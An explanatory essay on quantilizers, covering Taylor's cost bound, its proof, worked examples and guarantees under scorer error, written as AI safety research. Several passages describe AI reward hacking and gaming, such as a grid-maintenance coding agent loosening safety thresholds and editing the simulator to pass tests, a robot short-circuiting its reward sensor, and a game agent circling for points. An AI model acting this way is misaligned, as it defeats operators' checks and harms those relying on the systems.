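# Why a quantilizer's cost bound does not depend on the accuracy of its quality scorer

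## What is a quantilizer, and what does its cost bound say?

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that picks at random from actions that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. It starts from a distribution of actions that its operators already trust, such as what human workers do when they face the same task. It ranks those actions by estimated quality and draws one from the top few percent. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the design in her 2015 paper *Quantilizers*. She proved that, on average, a quantilizer does at most a fixed multiple of the harm that the trusted distribution does. The multiple depends only on the percentage it draws from, so it stays the same even when the ranking is badly wrong.

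### The trouble with maximizing

AI researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest number on average. This causes problems when the function leaves out something the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the November 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function doesn't penalize a market crash, it will prefer a plan that crashes the market to one that doesn't, even if the crash earns only slightly more.

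Small versions of this failure have appeared in simulations since the 1990s. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners for points went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over.

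Goodharting, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, happens when a proxy measure stops tracking what it stands for once people or programs select by it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the everyday example of test scores, which are a good sign of ability until teachers begin to teach to the test. The more they do so, the less a high score shows about ability.

A scoring error on a single result can be enough to make a maximizer choose the worst one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains. If both trains go straight, neither loses time. If one turns, it arrives late. If both turn, they collide. People value both going straight at 0.9, a turn by train 2 alone at 0.7, a turn by train 1 alone at 0.4, and the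 collision at 0. The agent's values are the same except that it puts the collision at 1. Its overestimate (the amount by which a score exceeds the true value) is therefore 1 for the collision and 0 for the other three results, and a maximizer chooses the collision.

Cross and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond railways. In any finite world where people prefer some states to others but rate none as perfect, a valuation with just one wrong entry can be catastrophic in this way. As they acknowledge, the theorem proves only that such valuations exist, and it doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

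The danger grows with the agent's competence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a capable agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and keep passing the tests by editing the simulator. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a code change accepted, let alone black out a region. The paper also proves that limited optimization pressure, between these two extremes, can improve on the starting point even when the proxy carries very little information about the designer's wishes.

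Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that clears a set threshold, is an older way to occupy that middle ground than Taylor's proposal. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) explain in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* why it gives little protection. If a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physics allows, which clears the threshold. Building a second agent that maximizes may well clear it too, an objection that MIRI raises in its announcement. Satisficing lets the system choose any plan that clears the threshold, whereas a quantilizer ties the choice to a distribution in which bizarre plans are rare.

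### How the selection works

The base distribution, γ, is the trusted distribution that assigns a probability to each action the agent might take. The scorer ranks those actions by estimated quality. In Taylor's paper it is a utility function, but it can also be a learned model, such as the ones in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* that predict which answers people will prefer. The top fraction, p, is the share of the base distribution that the quantilizer keeps after the ranking (Taylor and Carey write q).

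The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the best-scored action, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches p. If an action would push the total past p, only the part of its probability needed to reach p counts. Actions below the cutoff get probability zero. The quantilizer then divides each counted probability by p so that they sum to 1, which keeps their relative proportions the same.

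The top tenth is therefore measured by probability, regardless of how many different actions it contains. A thousand outlandish plans make up almost none of it if humans try them, in total, only once in a million attempts.

Suppose that human signallers at the junction send both trains straight in 80% of cases, turn only train 2 in 15%, turn only train 1 in 4.9%, and turn both by mistake in 0.1%. Suppose also that the scorer is the catastrophic valuation, which ranks the collision highest.

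| Result | Score | Signallers (p = 1) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turn (collision) | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 80% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At p = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution, so it imitates the signallers, taking the same actions at the same rates, mistakes included. As p approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, but Carey notes that it takes the best-scored action only from those the base distribution contains. If the signallers had no chance of turning both trains, the quantilizer would not cause a collision at any value of p, however high a collision scored.

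At intermediate values of p, such as 0.1, selecting by score increases the share of cases in which both trains go straight and neither loses time from 80% to 99%, but it also increases the collision rate tenfold.

MIRI describes the same tension in a system tasked with curing cancer. An imperfect goal might reward the system for lowering cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People who work on cancer practically never do that, so the plan has a tiny probability under γ, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to choose it.

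### Filtering human demonstrations

*Quantilization*, a short reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One obstacle is that nobody can write down a probability for everything a human might do. But an approximate version needs only recorded human demonstrations of a task. The operators score each demonstration, keep the top fraction, and either replay one of those at random or train a model to imitate them.

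Carey built quantilizers of this kind for three simulated tasks. For one of them, the Atari game Video Pinball, he ranked 380 recordings of human play by game score and trained a neural network on the best ones. Players can exploit a well-known loophole in the game by trapping the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there, scoring points without any real play. Carey stipulated that the designer does not want this trick.

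A maximizer can discover such a loophole even if no human ever used it. Filtering only selects from existing recordings, so keeping the top quarter can make the loophole at most four times as common. If one recorded game in a hundred used it, at most four in a hundred of the games in the top quarter can.

Operators who already have a model that produces human-like actions can filter its output instead. They draw a thousand candidate actions, score them all, and pick one at random from the ten with the highest scores, which approximates quantilizing with p = 0.01. Such a model is a learned imitator, trained to reproduce the base distribution, and it matches that distribution only approximately. Carey gives this mismatch and the limited supply of recordings as reasons why a theorem about exact quantilizers may not fully apply to a trained one.

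### The bound

The cost function, c, assigns each action a non-negative number for the harm it does, with larger values meaning more damage. A natural choice is the amount by which the action leaves things worse than doing nothing would, or zero if it leaves them no worse. Nobody has to know the function or be able to compute it, but it must not depend on how the agent selects its actions. For example, a collision must have the same cost whether a signaller or a quantilizer set the switches.

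The base cost is the expected cost of an action that comes from the base distribution without any selection. With Q<sub>p</sub> for the distribution from which the quantilizer draws, Taylor's cost bound is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_p}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)]$$

A p-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/p times the base distribution's expected cost. For a 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10%, that is at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it is at most 100 times.

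The junction example meets these limits exactly. If a collision costs 1 and every other result costs 0, the base cost is 0.001. The table gives an expected cost of 0.01 for p = 0.1 and 0.1 for p = 0.01, which are 10 and 100 times the base cost. No scorer could make the expected cost higher. A correct scorer would rank the collision last, so the top tenth would contain only trains going straight and the expected cost would be 0. The bound covers both cases because it is an upper limit, and a better scorer may lower the actual cost without changing that limit.

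Whether that ceiling is low enough depends on the base distribution. One collision per thousand pairs of trains would close a real railway, so a guaranteed maximum of ten per thousand is still too high. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with quantilizers, because the operators need a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is still likely to solve the task.

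The bound is puzzling because the scorer does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. Guarantees about learned systems usually weaken as the system's errors grow. Here the limit stays at 1/p times the base cost however large the scorer's errors are and wherever they fall, even if they are concentrated on the most harmful action. Yet the scorer alone determines which actions are kept, and selecting by a faulty score is what produces Goodharting.

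The cost bound holds for any scorer because the reweighting factor, an action's probability after selection divided by its probability under γ, is never more than 1/p. Raising the collision's score from 1 to a million changes none of the probabilities in the table.

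## Why does the bound hold for every scoring rule?

The proof of the cost bound has three steps, and no score appears in any of them. Write m(a) for the part of an action's base probability that the quantilizer counts toward p: all of γ(a) above the cutoff, none of it below, and possibly only some of it at the cutoff. The counted amounts add up to p, so dividing each of them by p gives the probability with which the quantilizer takes the action:

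$$Q_p(a) \;=\; \frac{m(a)}{p} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma(a)}{p}$$

The inequality holds because no action can count for more than its base probability. Carey proves it as a separate lemma, in which only the action at the cutoff needs an argument. He gives that action the part of p that the better-ranked actions leave over. This remainder is at most the action's base probability, because counting the action in full would bring the running total to p or more.

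The next step is to multiply both sides by the cost c(a). A negative number would reverse the inequality, but c(a) is never negative, so the direction stays the same. Adding up the results for all actions then gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_p}[c(a)] \;=\; \sum_a Q_p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{p}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)]$$

The scorer affects this calculation only through m(a). It determines which actions the quantilizer keeps, but not the factor 1/p by which their probabilities grow.

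What a better scorer does achieve becomes visible if one keeps track of the probability that the quantilizer discards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_p}[c(a)] \;=\; \frac{1}{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)] \;-\; \sum_a \big(\gamma(a)-m(a)\big)\,c(a)\Big)$$

The subtracted sum is the part of the base cost that comes from the discarded actions. An accurate scorer makes it large. If all the harmful actions fit within the fraction p, the quantilizer keeps all of them under the worst scorer, so the sum is zero and the expected cost equals the bound. If they don't fit, the quantilizer discards some of the harmful actions even under the worst scorer, and the expected cost stays below the bound. Since the sum can't be negative, no scorer can raise the expected cost above the bound.

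The bound holds even if the ranking has nothing to do with quality, as when the quantilizer ranks actions alphabetically or by coin flips. It also holds if an adversary who knows the cost function designs the scorer to do as much damage as possible. The kept fraction doesn't have to come from the top of the ranking either. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, asked in the comments whether it would be safer to sample between the 85th and 95th percentiles than above the 90th, since extreme scores are the least trustworthy. Both bands contain a tenth of the base distribution, so the bound for both is ten times the base cost. The lower band may do less harm in practice if the worst actions cluster at the very top, but whether they do depends on the scorer.

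The bound also holds for all cost functions at once. A railway might measure harm in injuries while its insurer measures it in money. They don't have to agree on how to weigh the two, because the same quantilizer causes, on average, at most 1/p times as many injuries and 1/p times as much financial loss as the signallers do.

### The probability of a harmful event

If c(a) is 1 for actions that cause some harmful event and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of that event. An event with probability e under the base distribution therefore has probability at most e/p after selection. When an action causes the event only some of the time, c(a) can be the probability that it does, and the same bound holds.

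This version applies separately to every level of severity. If human traders lose more than a million dollars on one trade in ten thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer loses that much on at most one in a thousand. If they lose more than a billion on one trade in ten million, it loses that much on at most one in a million. The bound on average cost alone doesn't determine how the losses divide between many small ones and a few enormous ones.

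When every option is equally likely under the base distribution, the event version reduces to counting. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that receive a wrong reward in some situations in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a household robot learns that it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the maximum reading. They find that quantilizing can make an agent more robust when situations with high reward greatly outnumber those with a corrupted one. Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 situations, 4 of which have a corrupted reading, and picks at random from the 200 with the highest readings. Even if all 4 are among the 200, it picks one of them at most 2% of the time. In the notation above, e is 0.004 and p is 0.2.

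This count doesn't depend on how large the false readings are. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but every example in their introduction violates that assumption. In the shower example, the observed reward is the highest possible, while the true reward may be zero.

They also prove a theorem about regret, the amount of true reward that an agent misses compared with the best possible agent. If the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The cost bound is compatible with this theorem because it compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, not with the best possible agent. A quantilizer with a worthless scorer can therefore stay within the bound without doing anything useful. The bound relies on the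 operators knowing that the base distribution is fairly harmless, rather than on knowledge about the reward.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a similar limit on reweighting for language models. They study systems that generate many answers, reject those that a learned safety model flags, and choose from the rest with a learned reward model. Some unsafe answers get past the filter, and choosing by reward can then make them far more common. The limit on this increase holds for any selection method that stays close enough to the distribution of answers that passed the filter. They stress that it can't remove the unsafe answers the filter has already let through.

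Their measure of closeness is in effect the average reweighting factor of the answers the system chooses. Capping this average protects less against rare harms than capping the factor for every action. With an average factor of 10, the probability of an event can rise from a base of 0.01% to about 3%, a 300-fold increase. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 can raise it only to 0.1%.

### A worked example

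Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded demonstrations of a task. Ten are harmful, at a cost of 100 each, and the rest cost nothing. The base cost is 10 × 100 / 1,000 = 1. The company scores the demonstrations, keeps the top 100, and replays one of those at random, so p = 0.1 and the bound is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

A perfect scorer ranks the harmful demonstrations last, so the expected cost is 0. A scorer that assigns random numbers keeps one harmful demonstration on average, so the expected cost is 1, the same as with no selection. The worst scorer ranks all ten harmful demonstrations at the top. The chance of replaying one is then 10 in 100, and the expected cost is 10, which equals the bound.

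The same arithmetic looks different when more of the demonstrations are harmful:

| Harmful demonstrations in 1,000 | Base cost | Perfect scorer | Random scorer (average) | Worst scorer | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 200 |

With 200 harmful demonstrations, the worst scorer fills all 100 places with them, and the expected cost is 100. The bound of 200 still holds, but it is useless because no demonstration costs more than 100. The event version has the same problem, since e/p is 2 and every probability is at most 1. Once the harmful share of the base distribution exceeds p, the bound no longer rules out the quantilizer causing harm every time.

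Operators who know more about the costs can calculate the worst case exactly. The worst scorer ranks actions by the harm they do, so the highest possible expected cost is the average cost of the costliest fraction p of the base distribution. This is a standard risk measure called the conditional value at risk. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives two equivalent definitions of it: the average over the worst fraction p of outcomes, and the worst average that can result from reweighting the outcomes when no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/p. The second definition fits a quantilizer exactly, because its scorer can reweight the base distribution only within that limit.

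The exact worst case equals the bound only when all the cost falls within a fraction p of the base distribution. If the other 990 demonstrations in the first row cost 1 each instead of 0, the base cost rises to 1.99 and the bound to 19.9. But the worst hundred demonstrations are then ten that cost 100 and ninety that cost 1, which average only 10.9. The bound is looser here because it also multiplies the small costs by ten, though a selection of 100 demonstrations can't include all 990 that cost 1.

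To compute the tighter figure, the company would need to know how costs are distributed among its worst demonstrations. The bound requires only the average cost across all demonstrations, which is easier to estimate and, for some kinds of harm, already recorded as an accident rate.

### Drawing a finite sample

The proof so far assumes that the quantilizer can work with the base distribution itself. In practice, operators have only a limited sample of actions from it, which is one of Carey's reasons for caution about trained quantilizers. A short argument removes this problem for expected cost.

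Draw N actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each of those k has a probability of 1/k, and the remaining draws have a probability of zero. For any particular set of draws, the expected cost of the chosen action is therefore at most the total cost of all N draws divided by k:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(\text{chosen}) \mid a_1,\dots,a_N\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a_i)$$

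On average, each draw costs as much as the base cost, so the sum on the right averages N times the base cost. This gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(\text{chosen})\big] \;\le\; \frac{N}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)]$$

Picking from the best 100 of 1,000 draws, or from the best 10 of 100, has the same limit as a quantilizer with p = 0.1, which is ten times the base cost. Small samples make the cutoff less precise but don't weaken the guarantee. With k = 1, where only the best draw is kept, the procedure is best-of-N sampling and the limit is N times the base cost.

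A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends a version of this procedure and remembers that it has good guarantees, but not how good. For expected cost, the guarantee is the same as for an exact quantilizer with p = k/N.

The reweighting factor stays within N/k only on average over possible sets of draws. Suppose humans take some disastrous action once in a million attempts. If it turns up among the 1,000 draws and the scorer ranks it in the top 100, the agent takes it with probability 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times its base probability. But the action turns up in only about one set of draws in a thousand, so the agent takes it at most once in 100,000 attempts overall, or ten times as often as humans do.

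For the same reason, a company with a single fixed set of recordings should compare the result with the average cost of that set. If harmful demonstrations make up 1% of what its workers do, 1,000 recordings will contain ten on average, but a particular set might contain seventeen. The worst scorer would then produce an expected cost of 17. Averaged over all the sets the company might have recorded, the expected cost is still at most 10.

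The argument also holds if the company trained the scorer on the same draws that it ranks. Statistical guarantees for a learned model normally require fresh data, because a model can memorize its training examples, errors included, and its accuracy on those examples then shows little about its accuracy elsewhere. This bound does not require fresh data because it does not depend on the scorer's accuracy. Whatever the scorer has memorized, the most it can do is place a draw among the best k, which gives that draw a probability of 1/k. The limit would be the same if the company's staff read all 1,000 demonstrations and selected 100 by hand, intending to cause harm.

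The draws don't need to be independent either. If one worker supplied fifty of the recordings and made the same mistake in each, harmful demonstrations would come in clusters, and results would vary more from one set to the next. But the average cost of a draw would not change, and the proof uses only that average.

### The converse, and where utility comes in

Quantilizers keep every reweighting factor at or below 1/p. Taylor also proved that any method that satisfies the cost bound for all cost functions must do the same. If a method takes some action a with probability greater than γ(a)/p, it violates the bound for the cost function that is 1 for a and 0 for everything else. The base cost is then γ(a), while the method's expected cost is more than γ(a)/p.

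Together, the proof and its converse show that any selection method can multiply the base cost by at most its largest reweighting factor, and that it reaches that maximum when the costs fall in the worst possible places. Operators who want a guarantee against harms they can't describe have to limit the reweighting factor of every action, since any action they exempt from the limit might be the one that does the harm.

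This explains why a quantilizer has to choose at random. Another reader of the introductory post asked why an agent shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile, since that would also avoid the extremes. In the example of 1,000 demonstrations, always replaying the same one raises its probability from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, a reweighting factor of 1,000. Avoiding the extremes doesn't stop a faulty scorer from putting a harmful demonstration at the 95th percentile, in which case the expected cost is 100 instead of at most 10.

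The difference becomes extreme when the set of possible actions is very large. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a robot's joint does, each exact action has a base probability of zero. Any method that settles on one action can then do unlimited harm relative to the base distribution. This includes methods that seem like a sensible compromise, such as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.

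However, many methods satisfy a cap on the reweighting factor, including imitating the base distribution without any selection and keeping a random tenth of it. Taylor uses utility only to determine which of the permitted methods is best. She proves in her optimality theorem that, of all methods that keep every reweighting factor at or below 1/p, a quantilizer has the highest expected utility according to its own scorer.

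The cap limits each action's probability to γ(a)/p, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The average score is highest when the best-scored action gets its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left. Any other assignment gives probability to a lower-scored action while a higher-scored one is still below its maximum, so moving probability from the lower to the higher would raise the average. Assigning probability from the top down in this way produces exactly the distribution of a quantilizer.

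The theorem concerns the utility that the scorer assigns, which may be wrong. At the junction, with p = 0.1 and the catastrophic valuation, the quantilizer causes a collision for 1% of pairs of trains and otherwise sends both trains straight, for an average score of 0.901. Always sending both trains straight scores 0.9 and also respects the cap, since it raises a probability of 80% only to 100%. By people's real valuation, in which a collision is worth 0, the quantilizer averages 0.891, while always sending both trains straight still averages 0.9.

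Another commenter on the introductory post considers the optimality theorem a more important part of the quantilizer work than the idea of keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour, which modern training methods already do in other ways. As the commenter explains it, the theorem is for operators who know nothing about costs except that a trusted policy keeps them low on average. That is a narrow case, since people who run a railway, for example, know that collisions are harmful and can remove them from the permitted actions before any ranking. The theorem matters for the harms they did not think to remove.

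### The conditions that the proof uses

Both versions of the proof require that no action has a negative cost, because they replace the cost of the kept actions with the cost of all actions. That step is valid only if the extra terms can't lower the total. If c also counted gains as negative costs, the base cost could be close to zero even though some actions did great damage, and multiplying it by 1/p would not give a valid limit.

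The cost function must also be the same before and after selection, even if an enemy who has studied the scorer chose that function. Whether the costs stay the same depends on how the operators describe the actions. Suppose loan officers read each application and then press a button to approve or reject it. If an action is just "press approve", its cost is low when an officer has read the file and much higher when a machine presses the button at random. The proof would then use one cost for the base distribution and another for the quantilizer. If the action is a complete way of handling applications, including reading them and responding to their contents, its cost can be the same in both cases. The cost must also belong to the action that the quantilizer selects, so the bound doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of separately chosen actions.

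Finally, the actions have to come from the base distribution whose cost the operators have in mind. If the operators believe that 1% of demonstrations are harmful, they will expect at most 10% of the actions to be harmful after keeping the top tenth. If the true share is 5%, the worst scorer can produce 50%. The inequality still holds for the distribution that supplied the demonstrations, but the operators have put the wrong base cost into it.

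Another question under *explained simply quantilizers* is whether a superintelligent system could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. It can't if it only ranks candidates drawn from the trusted distribution, because the variations share whatever small probability humans give to plans of that kind, and splitting that probability a thousand ways doesn't increase the total. But if the system also writes the list, it can make the dangerous plan arbitrarily common, and the low cost of human behaviour no longer limits the quantilizer's cost.

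## Where does scorer accuracy enter a guarantee?

The cost bound limits how much harm a quantilizer does, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer does its task well. Any guarantee of good performance depends on the scorer's accuracy. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because both multiply a quantity by 1/p, and researchers call that quantity "cost" in both cases.

In the cost bound, cost means harm. A train collision is equally harmful whichever scorer is used, so replacing the scorer does not change the base cost. But cost can also be defined as the scorer's overestimate of quality, in which case replacing the scorer changes the cost function.

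At the junction, the average harm and the average overestimate happen to both be 0.001, because the catastrophic valuation overrates a collision by exactly the harm it does. If the operators switch to people's real valuation, the average overestimate falls to zero, but the average harm is still 0.001 because the signallers make the same mistakes as before.

### A guarantee on true value

Taylor used cost in the sense of scoring error in January 2016, when she presented quantilizers as a response to Goodhart's law. Write U(a) for an action's score and V(a) for its true value, which includes everything the operators care about. Suppose they know that the size of the scorer's error, averaged over the base distribution, is at most k:

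$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}\big[\,|U(a)-V(a)|\,\big] \;\le\; k$$

The size of an error is never negative, and for any given scorer it is a fixed number for each action. The proof of the cost bound therefore applies to it unchanged, and the average error after selection is at most k/p. Since an action's true value can't fall short of its score by more than the error, this gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_p}[V(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_p}[U(a)] \;-\; \frac{k}{p}$$

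A quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/p. This limits Goodharting, since selecting by a score can multiply the score's average error by at most 1/p.

If scores and true values run from 0 to 1 and k is 0.02, the deduction is 0.2 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.02 it is 1, the highest possible score, so the guarantee is vacuous.

The junction shows that the deduction can't be smaller in general. With k = 0.001 and p = 0.1, the expected score is 0.901 and the deduction is 0.01, which leaves 0.891, exactly the true value that the quantilizer achieves. At p = 0.01, the expected score rises to 0.91, but the deduction rises to 0.1, and the true value is 0.81. The signallers average about 0.845, so quantilizing does better than copying them at p = 0.1 but worse at p = 0.01.

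The best p depends on how fast the score rises as selection gets stricter. Suppose the scores of actions from the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is again 0.02:

| Top fraction (p) | Expected score | Deduction (k/p) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
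| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Empty |

The guarantee is highest at p = 0.2. When scores are spread this way, the best p is the square root of 2k. If the scorer had a quarter of the error (k = 0.005), the best p would be 0.1 and the guarantee would be 0.9.

Taylor also showed that no other selection method has a better guarantee when operators know only k, the limit on average error. She imagines an adversary who chooses the true values within that limit. Against a method whose largest reweighting factor is 1/p, the adversary puts all the error on the action with that factor and lowers the expected value by k/p. By the optimality theorem, a quantilizer has the highest expected score of any method with that largest factor. The best choice is therefore a quantilizer with some value of p, or doing nothing if even the best quantilizer's guarantee is worse.

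Counting underestimates in k is more cautious than necessary, because they never make the true value fall short of the score. Vanessa Kosoy, who extended quantilization to sequences of decisions in 2018, uses the average overestimate, counting underestimates as zero. Suppose that out of 1,000 demonstrations, a scorer rates 100 too low by 0.15 and five too high by 1. Its average error is 0.02, but its average overestimate is 0.005, so the deduction at p = 0.1 is 0.05 instead of 0.2. The underestimates can still lower good actions in the ranking, which makes the quantilizer less useful but doesn't make the guarantee false.

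### Measuring the error

Operators can't check the score of every possible action, so they have to estimate k. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes doing this the way learned models are usually tested, by setting some examples aside during training, comparing the model's outputs on them with the truth, and adding a margin for chance. Unlike the cost bound, this estimate requires fresh examples, because k would look close to zero on any that the scorer had memorized. Gillen would use the result to choose p. In Gillen's view, the cost bound can't settle that choice by itself, because operators know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much.

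The margin for chance can be large. If errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 at 95% confidence for a test on 1,000 actions. At p = 0.1, that margin alone lowers the guarantee by 0.39. With a test on 100,000 actions, the margin would lower it by only 0.039, and sharper inequalities give smaller margins when most errors are close to zero. Theoretical limits that need no test examples can be much looser. Gillen cites one that puts the error rate of a program for reading handwritten digits at no more than about 16%, when the estimated true rate is 1.8%.

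The scorer's errors on rare disasters are the hardest to measure. Suppose ordinary actions are worth between 0 and 1, but once in a million actions humans cause a disaster worth −10,000, which the scorer fails to penalize. This adds 0.01 to k, yet a test on 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no disaster. The base cost is hard to estimate for the same reason, but accident records may cover millions of human actions, whereas testing the scorer requires someone to work out the true value of each action tested.

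An operator who knows more about a scorer's errors than their average size can sometimes get a better guarantee. A scorer that is always wrong by 0.02 has the same average error k as one that is wrong by 1 on 2% of actions and right on the rest. At p = 0.02, a quantilizer using the second scorer might select only actions overrated by 1, whereas the first scorer is never wrong by more than 0.02. The root-mean-square error is larger for the second scorer because it gives large errors more weight. If this error is s on the base distribution, the deduction is at most s/√p, because the average squared reweighting factor is at most 1/p. This lowers the deduction from 1 to 0.14 for the first scorer but leaves it at 1 for the second.

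*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same average square for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Its training method penalizes the χ² divergence, which is the average squared reweighting factor, minus 1, calculated over the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The paper proves that optimizing a proxy with this penalty can improve the true reward.

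A different formula applies when the scorer's error is limited on every action. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a scorer whose errors all lie within an interval of width M. Selection can then change the average error by at most M√(d/2), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected distribution has moved from the base distribution. For a quantilizer, d is at most ln(1/p), so the limit is 0.59M at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 the formula gives 1.07M, which is no help because two averages within an interval of width M can't differ by more than M. As the paper acknowledges, the inequality can be loose, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement at the task.

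### Counting corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of errors rather than their size, because a small limit on the size of every error would rule out cases like the robot in the shower. In their model, an agent moves between N states, each with a true reward and an observed reward from 0 to 1. The two rewards differ in at most m states.

For their simplest result, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for any threshold t between 0 and 1, at most a share t of the states has a true reward below t. For example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. They concede that agents can rarely stay in one state outside toy problems, but assuming they can keeps the argument short.

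Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, and stays there. At least (1 − t)N states qualify. In the worst case, m of these are corrupted and worth nothing, and the others are worth exactly t, so the average true reward is at least:

$$t\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-t)N}\right)$$

Raising the threshold makes the uncorrupted states more valuable but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupted one. The best compromise is t = 1 − √(m/N). The agent's regret is then at most this much per step in the long run:

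$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2$$

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupted, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.36 if 4% are. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1, the worst possible. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it may settle on a corrupted state without ever finding out that it is corrupted.

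This result is closely related to the k/p guarantee. Every state has the same base probability, and the agent keeps at least a fraction 1 − t of them. Since no error is larger than 1, the average error k is at most m/N. The size of each error doesn't matter because the calculation assumes that a corrupted state is worth nothing.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With t = 0.8, the quantilizing agent's average true reward over 100 runs was 0.05 with one goal tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four, though individual runs varied widely. Q-learning, a common training method that maximizes observed reward, got about 0.03 or less in each case. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid because at least 20 of the tiles have a reward of only 0.1,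 so high rewards are not common. The experiment still shows how much the agent gains when good states outnumber corrupted ones.

Choosing at random helps only if the agent randomizes over the right things. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and a great many others lead to a single corrupted state. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupted state, but a quantilizer that picks between the two states at random reaches the good one half the time.

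When an agent can't stay in one place, it has to choose between whole courses of action, many of which may draw their reward from the same corrupted state. Everitt and colleagues therefore group courses of action by the states that supply their reward. Their limit on regret can be much weaker in this case, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling collects little reward from any one state.

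### Hidden gains and hidden losses

An action may also have merits that the scorer does not measure. Carey allows for this in his robust reward problem, where true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward, which nobody has written down. He requires only that the hidden reward average at least −k over the demonstrations. He reasons that teachers may leave a requirement out of their instructions, but must then demonstrate it properly.

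Carey compares methods by their worst case over all hidden rewards that meet this condition. Which method does best depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be:

| Hidden reward of an action | Maximizing | Imitating | Quantilizing (p below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | No general guarantee | Average score − k | Average score of kept actions − k/p |
| Never below −b, no upper limit | Top score − b | Average score − k | Average score of kept actions − b |
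| No limit either way | No guarantee | Average score − k | No guarantee |

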